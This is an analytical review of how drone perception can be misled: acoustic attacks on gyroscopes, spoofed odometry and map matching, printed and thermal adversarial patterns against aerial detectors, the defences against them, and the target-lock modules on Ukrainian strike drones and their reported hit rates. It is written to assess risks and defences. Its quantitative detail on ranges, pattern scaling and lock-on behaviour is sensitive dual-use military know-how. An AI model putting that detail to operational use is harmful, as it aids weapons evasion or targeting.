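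The effect of false gyroscope readings depends on which system uses them. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an early experiment in which false readings went to the controller that keeps the aircraft level, and the researchers' drone crashed. *SoK* (2022), a survey of sensor attacks on robotic vehicles, cites work in which false motion data caused objects in the camera image to be missed, mislabeled or detected where none existed. Li and colleagues moved the camera mount, causing the drone to follow a different person.

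All of these attacks are limited by their short range. Zhou and colleagues put the reach of two early acoustic attacks on drones at around 10 centimetres. Li and colleagues sent sound through the air only in bench tests, with the loudspeaker about 10 centimetres below the drone's gimbal. For the flights, they fixed the sound source to the gimbal's housing. Only ten of their 110 physical trials were flights. In those, the tracker switched to the wrong person six times and failed in another way twice, a combined rate of 80 per cent, compared with 95.5 per cent overall. Li and colleagues conclude from the bench tests that an attacker does not need physical access to the drone. This is true in a narrow sense, but holding a loudspeaker 10 centimetres below a flying drone is hardly easier than attaching one beforehand.

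Other acoustic attacks, on a variety of devices, have worked from up to 7.6 metres. *SoK* lists a range of 37.58 metres with a powerful commercial loudspeaker, but this figure seems to be calculated rather than measured in flight. Li and colleagues suggest that long-range ultrasonic emitters or lasers could reach beyond 100 metres, but they did not test this. Sound pressure in open air is inversely proportional to distance, so a loudspeaker 10 metres away would need 100 times the pressure, or 10,000 times the acoustic power, of one at 10 centimetres. Air also absorbs ultrasound strongly. Darkness doesn't affect the sound itself, and the source doesn't have to be in front of the lens, but this attack requires the attacker to keep measuring where the drone and the people are.

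Sound can also affect a drone's estimate of its position, because navigation software adds up readings from motion sensors. *Siren Song* (2025) demonstrated acoustic attacks on the accelerometers in extended-reality headsets, which are similar to those in drones. If interference adds a false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared for 10 seconds, the calculated position will be off by 5 metres and the calculated speed by 1 metre per second. The speed error remains after the sound stops, so a minute later the position will be off by 65 metres unless another sensor corrects it.

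### Misleading a drone about where it is

Visual odometry estimates how far a drone has moved by tracking distinctive points on the ground from one image to the next. If a camera looks straight down from height h and the points shift by p pixels, the drone has moved x = h·p/f, where f is the focal length in pixels. At a height of 100 metres, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels means 2 metres of travel. A 5 per cent error in the height makes every step 5 per cent too long or too short, which adds up to 500 metres over a 10-kilometre flight.

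Some systems also build a map as they go, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). When the camera returns to a familiar place, the software can correct the error built up since the last visit. *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (2026) questions how much this helps at height, where the ground looks nearly flat and may be plain or repetitive. A drone on a one-way flight never returns to a familiar place, so it cannot make this correction.

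The simplest way to mislead odometry is to make the ground appear to move. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a drone's downward-facing sensor that worked from up to 3 metres away while the drone tried to hold its position. The attackers projected moving light onto the ground, as Guo and Tan note. The drone's software mistakes this movement for drift and steers the drone to cancel it. From 100 metres up, an image 1,000 pixels wide covers 100 metres of ground, so the projection would have to cover much of a field.

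A fixed pattern can also distort odometry. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that Nemcovsky and colleagues used patches at fixed positions to badly distort the estimated distance travelled, in simulation and in real-world experiments.

More recent tests have mainly altered recorded images. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) reports that tracking failed in 75 per cent of the frames in one recorded sequence at an attack strength of 0.05, and in 38.5 per cent of the frames in another at 0.10. The strengths tested went up to 0.30. Sequences that showed mostly bare floor were especially vulnerable, so drones flying over plain fields may be too. But an attacker would have to change the images inside the drone. Lost tracking is also less useful to an attacker than a believable false position, because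 the software can detect the loss.

The system in *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* matches a drone's view to a stored map by retrieving the most similar satellite image, then aligning the two in detail. The risk is a confident match with the wrong place. Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, studied this with recordings of a ground robot's journeys through an office and a university campus. They corrupted the numerical description that a network produces for each image, in some cases by copying in values from the stored description of another place. They also describe an earlier attack in which a highly textured patch made a SLAM program recognise places it had never visited, distorting its whole map.

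Nobody seems to have published a test in which an attacker misled a flying drone's map matching. Doing so from the ground would be hard. If the image in the earlier example is 750 pixels high, it covers 7,500 square metres, so changing a tenth of it would mean altering 750 square metres of ground. Season, light and the age of the map already make the ground look different from the map, according to *SASGeo* (2026). These differences may therefore be a bigger problem than deliberate patterns. Darkness, which helps DoubleStar, can stop map matching without any attack. Geoscan, a Russian drone maker, was still developing night navigation in September 2026 and planned to add a thermal camera, according to *Российские беспилотники научились ориентироваться без GPS и ГЛОНАСС* (2026). Russia has put map matching on some of its long-range strike drones, as UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4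 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems* reports.

### Checking one sensor against another

Navigation software commonly predicts each sensor's next reading and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. A large difference suggests a fault or an attack. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) describes a system that uses such differences to detect false satellite signals, then relies on the camera and motion sensors until the signals are trustworthy again. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) proposes comparing visual odometry with satellite positions, speed, motor commands and the software's combined estimate to find sudden errors in position.

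This works best when satellite positioning is available, but a drone most needs visual navigation when it is not. The US Navy has landed a drone on a pitching ship using only cameras, motion sensors and onboard electronics, according to Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*. A drone that flies this way has to check its camera mainly against its motion sensors. That comparison should reveal the acoustic attack on a gimbal, because the picture sweeps sideways while the gyroscope falsely indicates that the mount is steady. Li and colleagues consider the comparison a promising defence, but warn that a sophisticated attacker could deceive the visual measurement too.

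A second sensor helps little if the same interference affects both. Zhou and colleagues switched on the RealSense camera's infrared projector, which casts a known pattern as an extra measure of depth, but the false obstacle remained in every test. Their lights had probably washed out the pattern. Radar or ultrasound would be more independent of the camera, but Guo and Tan point out that cost, size, weight and power limit the use of radar and lidar (laser ranging) on small drones. Lidar can also be deceived. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a moving mirror to shift a lidar-based position estimate by up to 6.03 metres in real-world tests, despite the sensor's protection against interference.

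In MSUToday (2022), the university's account of DoubleStar, Yan suggested that lens hoods and updated software would stop the attack and would not be hard to introduce. The paper is more cautious, noting that a hood narrows the field of view and stops only the flare from lights outside that view, not direct glare. Software could look for overexposed patches, but ignoring them would be dangerous if a real obstacle were behind the glare.

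Rejecting a doubtful position estimate is often safer than using it, because the drone can continue on odometry for a while. Malone and colleagues simulated a detector that caught 75 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 25 per cent of normal images. When the robot ignored suspect positions and changed speed to avoid further attacks, its average error along the route fell by about half. But the detector's results were drawn at random with those probabilities, and the simulation made attacks much less likely at one of the robot's two speeds. A real detector that missed one altered image would probably miss the next similar one.

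Small, repeated errors are harder to reject than sudden jumps. If odometry is accurate to 2 per cent, software that receives a map position after every kilometre has to tolerate a disagreement of about 20 metres. A false position 500 metres away would fail this check, but ten successive errors of 20 metres in the same direction could each pass it and together leave the drone 200 metres off course. *SASGeo* proposes withholding a map position unless the type of terrain, the arrangement of objects and the recent sequence of views all support it, but so far this has been tested only on synthetic data.

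## Printed patterns tested against aerial detectors

An adversarial pattern on a vehicle's roof or a person's clothes can make a drone's detector miss the vehicle or person, or report it with too little confidence for the rest of the software to act on. These patterns work well on stored images. In outdoor tests, one team sharply reduced a detector's confidence from heights of 40 and 60 metres. Another team, flying mostly at about 120 metres, found no frame in which its patterns worked.

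### From stored images to car roofs

Early work used stored images. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), den Hollander and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO digitally pasted computed patterns onto aircraft in aerial photographs. Fairly small patterns could hide a whole aircraft from the detector, and a single pattern worked on several types of plane. Random noise of similar size was much less effective, so the patterns did not work simply by covering part of the aircraft. The team left printed patterns and other detectors to future research.

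Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patterns on or around three cars. They had full access to the detector, a version of the public model YOLOv3 that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. In a street filmed from a tenth-floor balcony, patterns on the roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value. Printed strips on the ground around the car cut it to 43 per cent for one car and 75 for another. In a car park filmed from a drone, the roof patterns cut confidence to 21, 51 and 75 per cent of normal for the three cars.

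These figures are ratios of confidence, not detection rates. A car that normally scores 0.9 would fall to about 0.18 in the strongest result, well below the usual threshold of 0.5, but only to about 0.67 in the weakest. The team also did not film a car with a random printed pattern. On stored images of the car park, a random pattern reduced confidence by 51 per cent, more than the computed patterns did outdoors on two of the three cars (49 and 25 per cent). On stored images of the street, a random pattern reduced it by 29 per cent, while the computed patterns on real roofs reduced it by 66 to 80 per cent. Only the street results are therefore good evidence that computing the pattern mattered.

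Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the experiment on stored images. They measured mean average precision, a standard score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections. A computed roof pattern reduced the score from 56 to 6. They attribute the fall mainly to the computed pattern, but a random pattern reduced the score to 20, which accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Their table of outdoor results repeats the eleven values of Du and colleagues, credited in the caption, so it does not report a second trial.

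The clearest failure of printed patterns was in a test by RAND, an American research organisation. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on stored images and outdoors. On stored images, one pattern reduced a detector's precision score from 45 to zero, while a random pattern reduced it to 27. The team then fixed patterns to the roof of a Jeep in the Californian desert and laid others along its route. None of the patterns worked outdoors, and they concluded that the threat from adversarial patterns may be overstated.

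The outdoor trial shows that a printed pattern can easily fail, but not that a better-scaled one would, because the patterns were badly matched to the test. One had been computed on satellite images in which it covered the equivalent of 48 metres of ground, but the team printed it about 1.2 metres wide. The patterns also mostly worked by producing false detections. With another detector, precision on stored images fell from 71% to 2%, but the share of real vehicles the detector found hardly changed.

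Newer studies have not settled the question. In *CDUPatch* (2025), Long, Jiang and colleagues put foam boards on car roofs and filmed them with two commercial drones. Three of the four authors work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. *CDUPatch* reports that the boards worked at distances of up to 90 or 100 metres and from every side of the car. The field evidence is mainly example images, with no count of flights or frames. One table with a "real world" caption gives success rates of 71.5 per cent for visible images and 75.6 per cent for infrared, but both numbers also appear among the scores on stored images.

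In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed patterns on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone. They count every frame in which the detector misses the person as a success, but describe no comparison flight in ordinary clothes. They designed the patterns for a camera only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. At 18 degrees, a drone 50 metres away is about 16 metres up. The design didn't cover steep downward views, in which a drone would see mostly the wearer's head and shoulders.

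The best-controlled study, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), is mostly a simulation. The team placed a 2-metre adversarial decal on the roofs or cargo beds of vehicles in a simulated city and compared it with an ordinary decal of the same size. Against four detectors, the adversarial decal succeeded in 3 to 7 per cent of cases and the ordinary one in 1 to 5 per cent, and the difference never exceeded 2.6 percentage points. The team then photographed printed decals on two toy vehicles, and none succeeded at the simulated heights. The 21 pairs of photographs are too few to rule out a true success rate of up to 13 per cent, and the team warns against applying that limit to real vehicles outdoors.

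| Physical test | Object and detector | Height or distance | Pattern | Light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, street | Two cars, YOLOv3 | 40 m | 1.2 × 0.8 m, roof | Sun and shade | Confidence at 20–34% of normal |
| Du and colleagues, car park | Three cars, YOLOv3 | 60 m | 1.2 × 0.8 m, roof | Sun for two cars, shade for one | Confidence at 21–75% of normal |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Jeep, Faster R-CNN | Mostly 122 m | 1.2 × 1.2 m, roof | Bright sun | No frame in which a pattern worked |
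| Long and colleagues | Cars, YOLO models | 10–100 m | 1.2 × 1.2 m, roof | Varied | Cars missed in example images |
| Yan and colleagues | Person, five detectors | Not given | Shirt and trousers | Outdoors | Rates shown only in a chart |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Toy vehicles, RetinaNet | 21–49 m, by scale | Scaled-down decal | Three conditions | Detected in 21 of 21 pairs, with and without the decal |

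### Why a pattern weakens outdoors

The farther a printed pattern is from a camera, the fewer pixels it covers in the image. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a board 1.2 metres wide spans 120 pixels at 10 metres, 20 at 60 metres and about 10 at 122 metres. Hartnett and colleagues computed their patterns at 160 or 320 pixels across, so at 122 metres this camera would blend about 16 or 32 pattern pixels in each direction into one image pixel, losing fine detail and keeping only broad areas of colour.

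A pattern also has to work over a range of sizes. In a purely digital test, Hartnett and colleagues found that a pattern stopped working when they shrank it to 89.5 per cent of its original size. A drone would produce the same change by climbing from 100 to 112 metres.

Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of height on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. With the camera looking almost straight down, their decal succeeded in 69 per cent of cases from 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60. A flat roof seen at an angle θ from the vertical appears shortened to cos θ of its length, which is half at 60 degrees. Success against the detectors showed no clear trend with angle, because the decal barely affected them at any angle.

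When the same team printed a chart of 216 colours, the printed colours were on average 46 per cent less vivid than those it had requested. Patterns designed from the start for the printer's real colours did better against three of six segmentation models, but slightly worse against two of the four detectors. Dull colours are therefore not enough to explain the failures outdoors, at least when the designer allows for the dulling.

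There is little evidence on the effect of shadow. Du and colleagues tested two cars on a street. Sun and shade made almost no difference for one, and the pattern worked better in shade for the other. The results on simulated weather are also unclear. Woo and Lee conclude that including rain, fog and snow in the design did not help, because the weather-trained patterns usually reduced the detector's confidence less than patterns trained without weather. But the weather-trained patterns reduced its precision more in all six comparisons.

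Motion blur matters most when the pattern appears small in the image. If the camera turns at 57 degrees a second during a 1/500-second exposure, the image smears by about 2 pixels. That hardly affects a board 120 pixels wide, but it is a fifth of the width of a 10-pixel board. The simulated images of Shrestha and colleagues contained no motion blur, so the attack could be harder in a real flight.

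Another reason for the gap is that a printed pattern cannot change from one frame to the next. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, and the segmentation model failed on all 24. The single pattern they had designed for every vehicle and height succeeded on 42 per cent of the same images. A pattern's success on the one photograph it was computed for is therefore weak evidence of how well a painted roof would work during a whole flight.

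### Patterns against unfamiliar detectors

An enemy will rarely have a copy of the drone's detector. On stored drone images, the patterns of Long and colleagues succeeded 58 to 70 per cent of the time against the detectors they were designed for, and 45 to 57 per cent of the time against others. This drop is much smaller than the one for the umbrella patterns when the tracker changed. But the team had fine-tuned all the detectors on the same drone image datasets that it used to design the patterns. A military detector trained on unpublished footage may have learned different features.

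Yan and colleagues found much larger differences in digital tests. Clothing designed against Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from that detector in 93 per cent of cases and from two others in 96 per cent, but from YOLOv3 in only 40 per cent. Clothing designed against YOLOv8 worked in 67 per cent of cases on that model and 14 per cent on YOLOv9, but in 79 per cent on Mask R-CNN, which has a very different design. Some detectors seem easier to fool than others, whichever model the clothing was designed against, and a detector's family name does not reliably indicate how easy it is to fool.

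Outdoor tests provide few measurable results. Hartnett and colleagues ran their footage through all four detectors, including those they had designed the patterns for, and none reacted. Long and colleagues describe their field trials as black-box attacks but give no reliable success rate.

### Changing apparent heat

A thermal camera forms its image from the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which depends on their temperature and their emissivity (how readily they radiate at a given temperature). Ink can change a surface's visible colour while leaving both almost unchanged, so a pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not appear in the thermal image at all. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) describes the reverse problem for patterns made for infrared.

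Early infrared attacks on person detectors used small light bulbs as heat sources, or special clothing. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) calls both effective but very complex to build. Later researchers used simple patches that rely on their shape and position to fool the detector. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59 per cent success rate in physical trials with cold patches in smooth, curved shapes. That result concerns pedestrian detection in general, so it is weak evidence for how the patches would perform on a small, distant figure seen from above.

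To fool a visible and a thermal camera together, an object must look misleading in both images. One method is to fix a cold patch to a colour poster. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing made partly of printed fabric and partly of aluminium film, which radiates little heat and so looks cold. The clothing fooled detectors that combine the two kinds of image in 99.6 per cent of cases in simulation and 71.0 per cent in physical tests. The work is aimed mainly at applications such as self-driving cars, not drones.

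Long and colleagues tried to get both effects from colour alone, since dark colours absorb more sunlight and become warmer. They use this formula for the surface temperature:

T = (α·G/(ε·σ) + T_a⁴)^(1/4)

Here α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G the strength of the sunlight, ε the emissivity, σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and T_a the air temperature, with temperatures in kelvin. In sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, with air at 20°C and an emissivity of 0.95, the formula gives about 106°C for a black surface that absorbs 90 per cent of the light and 46°C for a white one that absorbs 20 per cent. Real differences are smaller because the formula ignores cooling by the air.

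At night G is zero, so the formula gives every colour the temperature of the air. Such a board should therefore lose its infrared pattern just when a drone relies most on its thermal camera. The paper discusses sunny and cloudy weather but not darkness. *MEC-Patch* (2026) instead chooses materials from a library by both colour and emissivity, which could in principle preserve some contrast after dark. The study uses stored drone images from day and night.

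The published rates for these boards are also easy to misread. On one set of images, Long and colleagues report 71.5 per cent success against a pair of visible and infrared detectors. This equals the average of the separate rates, 69.2 per cent for visible images and 73.8 for infrared. With those rates, the share of cars hidden from both detectors at once could be anywhere from 43 to 69 per cent. Their example drone images show cars that both detectors missed, so one board can mislead both kinds of detector from the air, but how often this happens outdoors is unknown.

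### Defences and their cost

Adversarial training is one possible defence, and *ARMOR* (2026) applies a form of robust training to aerial car detection. Its test includes an attacker who knows the defence and computes a new roof pattern against it. The defended detector still found cars with an average confidence of 0.62, while the alternatives fell below the usual threshold of 0.5. But the attack was digital, and the 63 test images came from the same street as the training images.

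Training of this kind need not slow the drone's image processing, because the finished network can be the same size as before. It usually makes the detector somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. When the detector can already barely find a small, distant vehicle, even a slight loss of accuracy could matter more than the printed patterns it rarely encounters.

A second approach looks for the pattern and removes it before the detector sees the image. According to Woo and Lee, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that how well a defence locates patterns does not reliably predict whether the detector recovers the object. Shrestha and colleagues write that many such defences search for the dense fine detail typical of computed patterns. A printable pattern meant for use at a distance has less of this detail and might be harder to find, though they did not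 test this.

Searching every frame for patterns takes time. If a drone's computer needs 30 milliseconds to run the detector and another 30 to search for patterns, the rate falls from 33 frames a second to 17. A drone flying at 20 metres a second then covers 1.2 metres between frames instead of 0.6. The extra delay might be harmless while the drone is looking for a target, but not in the last second of an attack.

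Certified defences guarantee mathematically that no pattern up to a certain size can change the result. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* notes that the guarantee depends on strict assumptions, including the size and number of patterns. An approaching drone would soon violate the size assumption, because the pattern looks larger as the drone gets closer. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.2-metre board exceeds a 50-pixel limit once the drone is within 24 metres.

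Small targets are a problem for certified methods that run the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different area covered, and compare the results. A car 4.5 metres long spans only 45 pixels at 100 metres, so a cover large enough for a 50-pixel pattern would hide the whole car. These methods are also slow. A computer that handles 30 images a second would need 1.2 seconds to process 36 copies of a single frame.

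Adding a thermal camera makes the attacker's job harder, but Zhu and colleagues' clothing fooled detectors that combined visible and thermal images at an early, middle or late stage of processing. The attacker has to defeat both cameras if the software accepts a target that either one finds. If the software requires both to agree, the second camera makes hiding easier, because defeating either one is enough.

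Radar is harder to fool with a printed pattern because it does not depend on colour or surface heat. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested patterns on the hulls of uncrewed boats. Patterns designed with full access to the camera's detector hid 6 of 33 boats from a small model and 8 of 35 from a large one, but never made either model mistake a hostile boat for a harmless one. A boat the camera misses still leaves a radar track, and the study assumes the system would flag the mismatch. Even on a drone large enough to carry radar, this check would raise false alarms, because motion blur and low camera angles made the detectors miss some boats without patterns.

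## Target-lock modules on Ukrainian strike drones

Target lock on Ukrainian strike drones usually comes from an add-on module, which consists of software, a computer board smaller than a bar of soap, and sometimes a camera. Most of these modules go on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from the onboard camera. Makers, soldiers and reporters have described the modules in enough detail that they are probably the best-documented perception systems in military use.

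No maker or army appears to have published a test of a target-lock module against an adversarial pattern. Any estimate of how well the civilian experiments apply therefore has to be based on how the modules steer, which cameras and models they use, and the distance at which they lock on.

### From selection to impact

CSIS describes the procedure for VGI-9, which drone makers named as one of the most widely used modules. The pilot flies to the target area by hand, watching the video with an enlarged view in one corner. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. After finding a target, the pilot activates the lock and the module steers the final descent. The pilot can nudge the drone towards a particular part of the target until the link fails, after which the module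 continues alone.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, one of the leading Ukrainian makers. An employee drove an old car along a dirt road as the target. The pilot selected the car and let go of the control stick once a red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock. The drone, which carried no explosive, then flew to the car by itself. The company's module, TFL-1, can steer a drone for the last 500 metres of its flight.

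At an earlier demonstration by the same company, CSIS learned that one of the software's algorithms follows the target from frame to frame and another flies the drone, while a separate neural network keeps refining the target's outline.

A lock at 500 metres is outside the 200-to-300-metre range of a portable Russian jammer. It also removes the radio link's delay, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A car at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot steering by delayed video has to guess where the car will be.

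Hills can cut a drone's radio link as effectively as jammers. UNIAN's *Україна різко поліпшила ефективність ударів своїх FPV-дронів*, which summarizes late-2025 reporting by the French newspaper Le Monde, quotes a drone operator in Ukraine's military intelligence with the call sign Lincoln. He used TFL-1 against vehicles parked behind a cliff, where no radio signal could reach the drone. He locked on to them from above, and the drone descended without video or operator control.

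NORDA Dynamics makes a competing module, Underdog. *Ukraine’s Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that it works with most drones and the main flight controllers. In TechUkraine's *Ukraine’s NORDA Dynamics Lands $1M to Scale War-Tested AI Drone Technology* (2025), the company's chief executive calls it the most widespread system of its kind in the combat zone and cites tens of thousands of combat uses.

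There is no independent count to check this against. ISW wrote in June 2025 that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. Both statements may be true, because Ukraine makes so many drones that even thousands with AI would be a small share. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

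### A patch of pixels or a recognised vehicle

The simplest lock follows the part of each new frame that looks most like the patch the pilot selected. Suppose the camera records brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and a truck measures 100 on a sunlit road that measures 140. The truck then drives into shadow, and its brightness falls to 50. It now differs from the stored patch by 50, while the sunlit road differs by only 40, so the lock moves from the truck to the road.

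Real trackers also compare texture and shape, and some correct for changes in light. But a shadow across half a vehicle, or a branch in front of it, also changes its apparent texture and shape.

Earlier target locks tracked a set of pixels and could lose a target that passed through shadows or a line of trees. A network trained to recognise vehicles can find a lost vehicle again, provided its training images included vehicles in shadow or partly hidden. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent in autumn 2025 that this was among the biggest changes in his software.

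TFL-1 seems to combine the two methods. According to UNIAN, Azhnyuk told Le Monde that a green marker on the screen means manual control and a red one means the module is steering. A flashing blue marker means a second layer of the network has recognised the vehicle and is following it.

A tracker that locks on to pixels does not use a label, so a pattern that makes a detector miss a car may not affect it. A bold pattern on the roof might even help the tracker by giving it a distinctive patch to follow. Recognition copes better with shadow and trees but is subject to a detector's errors. The module's vulnerability therefore depends heavily on which result it uses when the tracker and the recognition network disagree, and The Fourth Law does not appear to have published that.

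Some newer modules recognise objects before the pilot chooses one. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes AURA AI, which draws a rectangle around each possible target and can distinguish classes of vehicle. The pilot confirms the attack, and the drone steers itself to the target. The manufacturer, TAF Industries, says that two Ukrainian brigades have tested the module in combat. Its product owner says the rectangles help pilots find targets they would otherwise miss. Pilots who come to rely on the rectangles may overlook a vehicle on the screen that the detector has missed.

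### Cheap cameras and public models

The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100 according to CSIS, and roughly $70 according to the Kyiv Independent. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Українськи виробники запустили масове виробництво дронів з донаведенням* reported that a complete drone with the module would cost 18,500 hryvnias, then about $450. A $70 module would be about 16 per cent of that. Since the drone destroys itself on impact, there is little money for a second sensor to check the camera.

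The camera is often the weakest part. Many FPV drones still send analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but low in resolution. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that most of the footage Ukraine has gathered since 2022 comes from cheap analogue cameras. She said software trained on it can tell a tank from a person but cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. An engineer in Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade, quoted by UNIAN, said that TFL-1 locked on to vehicles very well but struggled with people, and that it needed a better camera.

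Estimates of range differ widely. Lincoln saw TFL-1 lock on to a moving target at 400 metres. According to the makers' figures in 24tv.ua's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи*, the same module on a newer drone in 2026 can lock on at up to 1 kilometre to objects as small as one square metre and moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. CSIS writes that target recognition in combat has improved from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. But in May 2025 ISW quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer as saying that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

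Part of the disagreement may be over terminology, because tracking a target that the pilot has already selected takes less image detail than recognising it. The cameras also differ, and few of these figures are reported with the camera's resolution or lens.

The models are small because they have to run on inexpensive chips. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers prefer several specialised models, each trained on a limited set of images, to one large model. A specialised model is often more accurate on the footage it was made for, and engineers can retrain it quickly. But a narrower set of training images leaves more scenes outside the training distribution.

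Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a separate collection of images for testing models. For a given type of tank, these include different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. This is a sensible test of ordinary concealment, but none of these examples is a pattern computed to fool a model. A model could pass on all of them and still fail when a tank carries such a pattern.

Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* credits Ukraine's progress to retraining public models on combat footage. An attacker who downloads the same public model, such as YOLOv8, therefore has a model related to the drone's but not identical to it. The clothing tests by Yan and colleagues showed that a pattern made against one model may not work on another in the same family. The most relevant test would compare a public model with a version retrained on combat footage, but nobody seems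 to have published one. YOLOv8 is also a detector, so a pattern made against it would mainly threaten the drone's recognition software, not a target lock that tracks pixels.

### How often the drones hit

The best-known figures come from Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, which reported that autonomous guidance in the final approach raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The figures are based on interviews in which several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. The study does not list the targets or give the number of flights. Some of the interviewees also had modules to sell, and Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in drones.

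The study describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, although the rates it gives imply anything from a 3.5- to an 8-fold improvement. The baseline is the more doubtful of the two rates. Elsewhere in the study, operators say most FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. For a pilot who already succeeds half the time, a rate of 75 per cent would be a 1.5-fold improvement.

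The 80 per cent figure also predates the results. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* recounts that in summer 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, and predicted that drones with the new software could reach 80 per cent. A forecast that many in the industry had heard could easily have influenced what they later told an interviewer.

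| Source | Without the module | With the module | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews |
| Kyiv Independent, autumn 2025 | 20% | 80% | Maker's preliminary figures from one brigade |
| UNIAN, Lincoln's unit | Not given | 10 of 10 | Operator's account |
| UNIAN, Nemesis brigade | 50% | 10 of 20 | Pilot's account |
| 24tv.ua, 2026 | Not given | 2–4 times better | Makers' estimates, no test method |

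The two accounts from users are the most informative, despite their small samples, because they include the number of launches. Their hit rates also differ by more than chance would easily explain. Ten hits in ten launches are consistent with a true rate of 69 per cent or more, and ten in twenty with a rate of 27 to 73 per cent. The Nemesis result is no better than the brigade's usual rate. The pilot was unsure why the other ten drones failed but suggested poor cameras or Russian rifle fire.

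But a unit may save its modules for targets that an ordinary drone could not reach. A manually flown drone would have lost contact behind the cliff where Lincoln's vehicles were, so the fair comparison there is with a rate near zero.

ISW's account is much more sceptical. The manufacturer who doubted the FPV cameras had been testing machine vision for almost two years and called it "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances, but had trouble following moving targets and only worked "mediocrely" on the drones used at the front. An operator quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* (2025) also reported trouble with moving vehicles on uneven ground. In the same article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, judged that Russia's fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective.

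The sceptics and the makers may both be right, but about different products. Lincoln said he had tried dozens of drones with supposedly autonomous guidance before TFL-1 and that none had worked. The modules vary widely, and some have probably improved since ISW's assessment.

None of these sources gives the share of drones that locked on and then missed because the lock failed, which would be the most useful figure for assessing adversarial manipulation. A mission can also fail because of jamming before the lock, gunfire or a faulty warhead. If the link is down during the final seconds, the pilot has no video of them and cannot tell a miss caused by a misled tracker from any other miss, unless another drone films the attack.

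### A Swedish drone that chose its own target

With most of these modules, a person still selects the target, but a Swedish drone selected its own in a trial reported in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the flight, which took place at a winter demonstration by the weapons maker BAE Systems Bofors with software from the Swedish company Scaleout. The drone searched an area for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio link.

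People had set the parameters in advance, and a pilot stood by to take over. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

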